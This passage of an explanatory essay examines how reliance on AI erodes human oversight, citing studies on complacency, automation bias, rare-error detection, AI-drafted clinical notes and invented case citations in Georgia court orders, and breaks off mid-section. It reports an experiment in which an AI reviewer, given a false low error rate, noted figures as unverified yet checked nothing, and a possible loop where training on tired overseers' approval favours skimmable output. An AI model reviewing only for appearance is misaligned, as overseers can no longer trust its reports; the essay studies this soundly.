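# How over-reliance on AI builds hidden risk: unchecked errors, lost skills and operators unprepared to step in

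## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a system's output more often, or with less checking, than its accuracy on the task warrants. Organisations that use AI for serious work commonly have a person catch its mistakes, which is known as human oversight or having a "human in the loop". Some safety researchers argue that this safeguard weakens through use. They say that small lapses accumulate unnoticed while the person becomes less able to correct the system, and eventually a serious error reaches someone who cannot correct it.

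An invented example shows how that might happen. A hospital bought software that reads brain scans for bleeding. At first the radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, read every image before looking at the software's answer. The software was nearly always right, so they began to look at its answer first, and by the third year most of them spent only a few seconds on any scan it had marked clear. They missed a few small bleeds that way, which went undiscovered because nobody rechecked the scans. Two junior doctors joined the department and never worked a night without the software. Then the hospital replaced its scanner. The new images differed slightly from those the software was trained on, and one night it marked a scan with a large bleed as clear. The junior doctor on duty thought the image looked odd but could not say why. The consultant she phoned had not read such a scan unaided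 for over a year. By the time they agreed to overrule the software, it was too late to operate.

The argument behind this story has five premises:

1. People check a system less as it proves reliable.
2. Uncaught errors and looser habits build up unseen.
3. The skill to correct the system fades, or never forms.
4. When a serious error comes, the operator cannot correct it in time.
5. The resulting harm is large enough, set against what the AI saves, to be worth paying to prevent.

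Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims that experiments or accident records can provide evidence for or against. Premise 5 is a judgment about trade-offs, and someone could accept the first four and still reject the conclusion. If the hospital's software finds two hundred bleeds a year that tired doctors used to miss, that benefit may outweigh the harm of one terrible night in three years, and the money for extra training might do more good elsewhere.

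The premises are also more independent of each other than the story suggests. A radiologist who checks every scan could still lose skill, because agreeing with an answer doesn't give the same practice as finding it. An operator with every skill intact could still fail if the error leaves too little time to respond. So a critic who refutes one premise has not refuted the others, though the full conclusion needs all five.

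Losing a skill to a machine is often harmless. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain that this is true of calculators because they are highly reliable, they replace a narrow skill, and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not yet reliable enough across the many things people use them for, and that the abilities at risk include critical reasoning, which people need to judge the output. On this reasoning, the argument is strongest for systems that are good enough that people stop checking them but still wrong often enough, or badly enough, to need checking. Improving a system can therefore increase the risk if people stop checking it too soon, though further improvement can reduce it.

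### Over-reliance, complacency and automation bias

Over-reliance refers to how people act, regardless of whether they trust the machine. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it, despite having the knowledge to spot the problem. A programmer may distrust the tool and still accept the code because the deadline is tonight.

Ibrahim and colleagues count the acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance. Another approach is to compare how much people check with how much the system's accuracy warrants. By that standard, a programmer who tested the code as carefully as the tool's record warranted and still missed a flaw was unlucky rather than over-reliant, while one who never checks is over-relying even when the code is sound. This matters for premise 1 because checking a reliable system less than an unreliable one is sensible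 up to a point, and leads to trouble only if checking falls further than the system's accuracy justifies.

Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has seldom failed. For example, on 10 June 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the ship was about 17 miles from where its watch officers believed it was. The NTSB also found that, about 52 minutes after departure, an antenna cable had separated and the satellite positioning receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The officers said the autopilot stayed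 engaged until the grounding, more than 32 hours after the ship left port. The NTSB blamed their inadequate monitoring for the ship's drift off course and judged that ordinary good watchkeeping could still have prevented the grounding. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence that the system is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. One of their cases is the UK Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, being wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement. The software was not AI, but those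 who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the accounts were wrong, despite substantial evidence to the contrary. The bias is probably not the whole explanation, as Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher on the case who calls it a gross failure of management.

Complacency concerns how closely people monitor automation, while automation bias concerns how they use the evidence in front of them. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one. It therefore looks more like a way of dividing limited attention than like laziness, which is one reason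 to doubt that telling people to be careful will eliminate it.

### Latent conditions

Premise 2 draws on the study of industrial and medical accidents. *Human error*, by the psychologist James Reason (2000), separates two kinds of cause, active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a slip, a misjudgement or a broken rule. They do their damage at once, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, writers of procedures and senior managers, and they can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. At Chernobyl, the active failures were that operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Reason argues that such acts nearly always have a history. In his account, part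 of the history at Chernobyl was that the Soviet Union had no culture of reporting mishaps so that people could learn from them.

In the invented hospital, the junior doctor's delay is the active failure. The latent conditions are older: a rota that gives each radiologist more scans because the software saves time, and a required check that staff have largely stopped doing properly. Reason stresses that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken, and buying the software may well have been right. The example stretches his idea a little, because much of the hospital's weakness came from staff becoming less careful, which nobody in management chose or noticed.

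Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident can happen only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. With an AI system and its overseer, though, the slices affect each other. Suppose the software reads 20,000 scans a year and gets one in 200 wrong, which makes 100 errors. If the doctors' catch rate, the share of those errors they notice and correct, is 90 per cent, ten get through. Now suppose the software improves to one error in 1,000, which makes 20 a year, and the doctors relax until they catch only 40 per cent. Twelve errors then get through, so patients are slightly worse off even though the software makes a fifth as many errors. These figures are invented, and experiments are needed to establish whether catch rates really fall that far. But they show why premise 1 matters to premise 2. Overseers can catch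 a smaller share of the software's errors because it makes fewer of them.

Reason's paper also supports the word "unseen" in premise 2. He repeats a description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event", meaning that people keep a system safe by constant small adjustments, and the successful result draws no attention. A quiet year in the hospital therefore looks the same whether the doctors are catching everything or have not yet faced anything serious. The weakness builds up unnoticed, but Reason was hopeful. He argued that although the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, an organisation can find latent conditions and remedy them before anyone is hurt.

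### The ironies of automation

The third and fourth premises go back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where a computer handled normal running and a person had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part of the work and gets little design attention. The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

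Taking over from an automated system requires both physical skill and knowledge. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. People also recall best the knowledge they use often, and they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing what follows. Operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary running does. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have.

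Even if operators kept their skills, they would also need to know the current state of the process before taking over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She saw a deeper problem in asking operators to judge whether the computer is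 doing its job well, when the plant's owners installed it because it does that job better than they do. If the computer works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's last irony matters most for the argument. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

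The paper has greatly influenced thinking about automation, as Strauch's later review of *Ironies of Automation* records, but it offers more argument than proof. Bainbridge drew on a handful of studies and on what she knew of particular plants (in one, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual), and she did not measure how fast skills fade. Her conclusions apply only partly to AI. A lawyer has days to review an AI-drafted contract, and the contract won't become unstable in the meantime, as a plant process can. But engineers can usually set alarms on a plant's temperatures and pressures, while a fluent wrong answer from a language model may not trigger any alarm.

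### Human oversight as the safeguard for AI

The argument matters in practice now because laws and companies rely on human overseers, whose abilities it calls into doubt. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design the systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override the output and bring the system to a safe stop. The rule mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a modest demand, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch or to reach a minimum rate. The high-risk rules are not yet binding. After amendments in 2026, they will apply in two stages, on 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products,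 on 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025) from the European Parliament's research service.

Chatbot providers likewise warn that their systems make mistakes and advise users to check important information, and coding agents stop to ask permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) collects many such instructions and argues that users have almost no means of following them. The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little direct instruction. Users have to judge an agent's plans, tool choices and long records of intermediate work, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

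Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this that "oversight degrades the overseer", a stronger claim than Bainbridge's. They argue that extended use of AI wears down the judgement and skill needed to supervise it. They also describe a danger that the plants Bainbridge wrote about did not have. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job even harder. They present this loop as a possibility and do not report having observed it. Most of the remedies they propose are changes to how agents are designed and how organisations staff and train for oversight.

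Records of harm give the worry some support, though less than they first seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to search the 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without checking it adequately. The yearly number of these cases rose between 2015 and 2025, but their share of all incidents stayed broadly steady, as one would expect if people were using more AI and checking it about as badly as before. The database also includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it provides little evidence about undetected errors.

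Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search engine results. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still under way. This makes overseeing an agent harder than searching, but it does not show that people cannot learn to do it. Their evidence of decline in AI users includes users' own reports of flagging attention and early brain recordings from people writing essays with a language model. Neither measures how many of a system's errors an overseer misses after the system has worked well for months.

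## Why people check less as a system proves reliable

A person who has used a reliable system for a year may check it less because its errors have become too rare to be worth looking for. A long run without failures may also have dulled their attention. Or they may look as hard as ever and still find fewer errors, because people tend to miss things that seldom appear. Only the first of these is a deliberate choice, and it can be a sensible one. An organisation that sees only a falling number of corrections can't tell which of these is the cause, or whether the system has simply improved.

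### Saving effort when errors are rare

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a sensible worker would spend checking an AI draft. Suppose a share q of drafts contains an error. Finding an error that is there takes t minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/t), so each extra minute of looking achieves less than the one before. A found error takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, often to somebody else. The worker should keep checking until another minute of it would save less than a minute. That point comes when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to

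q* = t / (c − R)

If q is below q* to begin with, checking doesn't pay at all.

Lijo's example assumes that it takes five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that is missed, which puts q* at about 0.85 per cent. When one draft in ten is wrong, the worker should check for about twelve minutes and will catch 92 per cent of the errors. When one in fifty is wrong, they should check for about four minutes and will catch 58 per cent. When one in a hundred is wrong, they should check for less than a minute and will catch 15 per cent. In each case, about 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error, so a falling catch rate does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. In this model, a better AI system makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of drafts sent out with errors until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

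The doctors in the invented hospital relaxed further than that, and their catch rate fell to 40 per cent when the software improved. If they had been checking sensibly to start with, then under the model their catch rate would have fallen only to 50 per cent, and no more errors would have got through than before.

In Lijo's model, a worker who overrates the AI shows that kind of excess. A worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about twelve minutes a draft but lets through ten times as many errors, as long as the true rate is high enough that some checking still seems worthwhile. Once someone has dealt with those errors, the net loss is about 33 minutes a draft. Believing errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about seven minutes. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, but however they search, a worker who expects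 fewer errors has no reason to check more.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up nine lines in company filings to check the figures in a draft brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30 per cent of the drafts. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model let no wrong figure through. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so errors escaped only when it had not looked up such a line. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified did not solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then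 checked nothing.

This result is worrying for organisations that use one AI model to review another. It is much weaker evidence about human reviewers, who seldom see the costs of their mistakes written out and may not do the calculation even when they do.

### What a run of success does to attention

The worker in Lijo's model starts with a fixed belief about the error rate, but people form their beliefs as they use a system. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular AI users about times when they had accepted AI output without careful checking. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Others chose to check less when a task mattered little or time was short, which is close to the best strategy in Lijo's model. But one said that when really busy they might not even realise they were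 accepting output unchecked, and another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also found complacency when other tasks compete for attention. The same person can choose to check less for good reason and, later that day, skip checks without noticing.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two, the code had a hidden defect but passed the tests, although the instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. For example, one program for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero, but rerunning the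 supplied example might not have.

Participants handled 71 usable instances of a task with a hidden defect. The table shows how many reached each stage.

| What participants did | Instances, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked for a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

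They fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent. Few of the 43 failures came from doing nothing. Participants relied on the supplied tests alone in only six instances, while in 23 they did some general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. If a manager had asked whether they had checked the code, they would have said yes nine times out of ten.

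The manager would not have spotted the failures from the participants' confidence either. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. Time was a better guide, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, so some of the failures probably reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of care.

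A single good result may be enough to restore trust. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, though, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of hidden defects before meeting a visible failure as after it. They also did better in the second half, after seeing how their earlier solutions had fared. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the experiment can't show how a long run of good results would affect checking.

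### Missing what is rare

Even an attentive person may miss an error because errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect seems to grow as targets become rarer still. Players of a game about finding illegal items spotted 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

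*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes past experiments on why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings changes little. Mainly, they want more evidence before reporting one, and they may also give up sooner. Earlier studies found similar patterns in radiologists and airport security officers, so training and experience don't seem to remove the effect.

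Wanting more evidence for something rare is reasonable if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. It is a mistake when a miss does far more harm, as with a tumour or a bomb. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, written for Scientific American by one of the researchers, argues that we have little voluntary control over this tendency, and that telling ourselves the rare thing matters is not enough. Lijo's worker, by contrast, would check more as soon as the stakes rose.

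Psychologists disagree about what causes the low-prevalence effect and how easily it can be reduced. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct an answer they had just given, which suggests that some misses come from answering too fast. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which studied planted targets as a remedy, reports that later attempts to reduce the effect have had less success. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and complacency overlap more than their separate names suggest.

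It is uncertain how far the effect carries over to checking AI. The work resembles these searches because errors are rare, and a good system's error rate may be well below the 1 per cent that Wolfe's team used. But the effect seems to depend heavily on feedback. Caruso and colleagues report that in experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. People who approve AI output often never find out whether they were right, so the laboratory figures could overstate the problem for AI, although other experiments found a weaker version of the effect without feedback.

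Where the effect does occur, a second reviewer may help less than an organisation expects, because adding reviewers cancels out errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, a 2026 field experiment, starts from the concern that reviewers who see the same low rate of targets will tend to make the same mistakes.

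### Lower catch rates behind a steady average

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Some people answered unaided. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, or worked through the question in smaller parts, many of which Google's Gemini had already filled in. The researchers took the most common answer among three people for each question.

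They then looked separately at the questions that the AI model got wrong when it answered alone. On those that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while people who saw its candidate answers were right 20.6 per cent of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 36.2 and 21.8 per cent. Yet accuracy over all the questions changed little, at 62.5 per cent for unaided people, 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's help and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's.

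The fall barely shows in average accuracy because help from an AI model also improves people's answers where the model is right, and the model is right more often than it is wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet gets about 653 right and 347 wrong. Unaided people answer about 127 of those 347 correctly, and people with Sonnet's help about 71, a loss of 56 correct answers. On the other 653 questions, help raises people's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, a gain of about 48 correct answers. The net loss is about eight answers in a thousand. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would see almost no change, although its staff now correctly answered little more than half as many of the questions the AI got wrong.

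If the AI's answer would otherwise stand, the reviewer is there to make those corrections. Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. People judging detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot were right 89.7 per cent of the time unaided, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's. Help made them more accurate on the safe plans, so here too the gain partly offset the loss.

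This is good evidence that an average can mislead, but less direct evidence for premise 1. Shi and colleagues can't establish that they assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The unaided group never saw the AI's answer, so their 36.7 per cent measures independent judgement and is only loosely a catch rate. Above all, the researchers chose questions that AI models found hard, and the two models were wrong about a third of the time, so people had no good record to make them complacent. The drop looks more like automation bias than complacency, and it could have happened the first day someone used the AI.

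An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a milder effect. People saw two suggested answers to each of 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The suggestions neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed people on the questions where they most needed to disagree with the AI.

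### Reviewers who do better with AI, and some who trust it too little

AI help does not always weaken review. A court can issue a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't respond to a claim, after checking that the claim meets certain legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that indicates whether a debt claim meets each requirement and cites the supporting passage in the case files. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 25.9 per cent faster and 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were more accurate than either unaided students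 or the assistant alone.

The citations probably help explain this, because they make an answer quicker to check. In Lijo's example, cutting the time it takes to find an error from five minutes to one would lower q* from 0.85 per cent to about 0.17 per cent. The worker would then let through a fifth as many errors with the same AI system.

The study also shows that human review without AI can be poor. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgment, and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen requirements to check. An AI assistant could therefore leave such a court with fewer errors than before, even if it made some reviewers complacent.

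But the experiment lasted only four hours, including training, which left little time for complacency to develop. Worledge and colleagues warn that users may come to rely on the assistant too much or too little over weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study with the court. Their results so far show that well-designed assistance can improve review at first, but not whether the improvement lasts.

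Some professionals check AI more than they need to, or reject advice they should take. Evidence on this from recent medical studies is thin. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, radiologists seemed to double-check a tool's suggestions whether or not it had marked a tumour, which took extra time. The tool raised many false alarms, though, so they may have been right to be wary. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* gives clearer evidence that an imperfect tool's advice can be worth taking. The radiologists were better than the AI at finding fractures in children with brittle bones. Even so, when they changed their answer to agree with the AI, the change was right in most cases, so they would have done worse if they had never deferred to it.

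Data from Shi and colleagues may show the same problem. Of the questions Sonnet got right by itself, people who saw its candidate answers still got about one in six wrong. Some may have rejected good advice, although the candidates they saw did not always match the answer Sonnet gave alone.

In Lijo's figures, distrust wastes seven minutes a draft and misplaced trust wastes 33, but the figure for distrust counts only unnecessary checking. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning also loses the benefit of that warning, which can do far more harm than losing seven minutes.

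### When checking less is sensible

None of these experiments followed people through months of good results, so they can't show how far checking falls in ordinary use. They do help identify when checking less would be a mistake. By Lijo's account, it is sensible to stop checking when the error rate is below q*, but someone has to establish that the rate is that low.

Lijo uses a rule from medical statistics to work out how many outputs an auditor must check. If a system gets a share q of its outputs wrong, the chance that n outputs in a row are all correct is (1 − q)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below q, the auditor needs a run of correct outputs long enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent or less. That takes about 3/q outputs, all carefully checked and all correct. Lijo's threshold of 0.85 per cent requires 352, and a threshold of one error in a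 thousand requires about 3,000.

The test is also hard to pass. A system that makes one error in a thousand would get through 3,000 audits without a failure only about one time in twenty. A system ten times better would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. Users tend to stop checking on far less evidence. After twenty good results, a programmer can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 14 per cent, and that assumes they would have noticed any errors in those twenty.

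The evidence sometimes justifies skipping the check. In Lijo's experiment, the AI model that wrote the drafts made no mistakes in 140 briefs to which Lijo had added no errors. That puts its error rate below about 2.1 per cent, if each brief counts as an independent test. At the prices in the reviewer's instructions, a full check was worth making only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were wrong. Lijo concludes that skipping the review would have been reasonable, but only because someone had counted the mistakes.

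The required number of audits grows with the harm an error could do. If an escaped error took up 60,000 minutes of work (about a thousand hours) instead of 600, q* would fall to roughly one in 12,000, and an organisation would need about 36,000 clean audits before it could justify dropping the check. Few organisations could reach that number for a single kind of task. When an error could kill someone, a decision to stop checking will usually rest on judgement rather than a proven record.

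How much people check also depends on whom the errors harm. A reviewer with a deadline saves time by checking less, while a missed error may harm a patient, a defendant or a colleague in another department. The reviewer may then be acting sensibly from their own point of view but checking far too little to protect everyone else. This can happen without any lapse of attention, and better information about the error rate would not fix it.

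Even a well-earned record covers only the system and the kinds of task and material that the auditors examined. In the invented hospital, three years of good results were weak evidence of how the software would handle images from a new scanner. If the doctors had stopped checking altogether because of those results, they would also have stopped collecting the evidence that could show a change in the error rate.

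## What builds up when errors go unchecked

Premise 2 is that uncaught errors and looser habits build up unseen. Whether errors build up depends on how long each one lasts. If a radiologist misses a bleed on a scan, the patient may die, but the miss doesn't make the next patient's scan harder to read. A false allergy stays in a patient's record, and every doctor who later chooses a drug for that patient may rely on it. A defect in a billing program also persists. If the program ignores refunds, every bill with a refund is wrong, and other programmers may build reports on the wrong totals.

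An uncaught error counts as quality debt only if it stays in records, code or documents, people build on it, and it will cause problems later. The boundary is not sharp, because the radiologist's mistaken report of a clear scan also goes into the file, and a colleague who compares next year's scan with it will be relying on the mistake.

The number of lasting errors can level off over time. Suppose a department adds 100 a month, and each month 5 per cent of those already there disappear because somebody corrects them or nobody needs the record any more. The total stops growing at 2,000, when the 5 per cent that disappear each month equal the 100 added. If only 1 per cent disappear each month, it levels off at 10,000. The total therefore depends as much on how fast people find old errors as on how many new ones they let in.

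### Errors that stay in clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI to write up consultations, and one large study gives a basis for estimating how many errors might remain in the records. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They tried 18 combinations of instructions and workflow on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

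Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) were hallucinations, meaning that nothing in the transcript supported them. The notes also left out 1,712 clinically important sentences from the transcripts, or 3.45 per cent of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences. Both rates are per sentence, and a note contains many sentences. The study's counts therefore imply about 4,200 hallucinations in 10,000 notes, rather than the 147 that would result if 1.47 per cent were a share of notes.

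The table scales those counts up to 10,000 notes and applies the two catch rates from the invented hospital.

| Type of error | In 10,000 drafts | Left if doctors catch 90% | Left if doctors catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations | 4,244 | 424 | 2,547 |
| Major hallucinations | 1,867 | 187 | 1,120 |
| All omissions | 38,044 | 3,804 | 22,827 |
| Major omissions | 6,356 | 636 | 3,813 |

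About 820 major errors stay in the records at the higher catch rate, and about 4,900 at the lower one. Using a single catch rate for both types of error probably overstates how many omissions doctors catch. A doctor can see a false sentence on the page, but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing. TechTarget reports that researchers who tested AI-drafted discharge summaries reviewed by doctors also named omissions as the biggest remaining hurdle.

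The table is a poor forecast for any particular product, because it averages over good and bad set-ups of an old model. In one of the best set-ups, Asgari and colleagues found two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. At that rate, 10,000 drafts would contain 800 major errors. Doctors who caught only 40 per cent of them would leave 480, fewer than careful doctors leave in the average case. Twenty-five notes are too few to rely on, but improving the drafts may sometimes prevent more errors than improving the checking. Attempts to improve the drafts can also backfire, which the researchers discovered only by counting errors. When they had the model list the facts in a transcript before writing the note, they found 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes.

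Medical records also had errors before AI. Earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The studies may have counted these differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, AI adds to the buildup of errors only if the notes doctors now sign are worse than those they would have written themselves.

The researchers did not track which errors in the notes later doctors relied on, so the table shows how much debt could arise but not how much harm it would cause. Some of the errors seem likely to last. In 56 of the 191 hallucinated sentences, the model denied something the transcript supported. A doctor who finds the contradiction months later, without the transcript, may have no way to tell which version is true.

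### Invented cases in a court order

An error becomes harder to correct once someone with authority adopts it. In October 2023 a woman asked a court in the US state of Georgia to reopen her divorce. Her husband had given notice of the case only by publication, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial judge denied her request in an order that relied on two of those cases and that the same lawyer appears to have drafted. The judge signed it in May 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

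The wife pointed out the invented cases when she appealed. The lawyer's brief did not address this, and 11 of its 15 citations were also invented or irrelevant. In June 2025, about 13 months after the judge signed the order, the Court of Appeals of Georgia cancelled it in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The appeal judges suspected that AI was involved but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

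Their ruling also explains how such an error can survive an appeal. The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. She overcame that presumption because the two cases cited in the order did not exist, which anyone could check. If the lawyer had misdescribed real cases instead, the error would probably have been harder to expose.

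In a later Georgia case, a prosecutor admitted using AI to draft her briefs against a new trial for Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder, and the trial court's order refusing one. She acknowledged that nobody had independently verified the citations, according to the ruling published by FindLaw. Nine citations in the order referred to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. Law & Crime reports that the prosecutor's draft ran to 37 pages and the final order to 33, so somebody had edited the text without removing the faulty citations. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court cancelled the order and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the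 justices also barred both sides' lawyers from writing the replacement.

In both cases a higher court eventually removed the error, so the legal system's checks did some good. But higher courts review only the orders that someone has the money and motive to appeal, and we can't tell from two cases how many other orders with errors are still in force.

### Why a steady count of corrections can mislead

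Organisations usually know how many errors they have caught. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out why that number says little about the rest. If reviewers handle V outputs, a share p contains an error, and d is the catch rate, then

- errors caught = V × p × d
- errors left = V × p × (1 − d)

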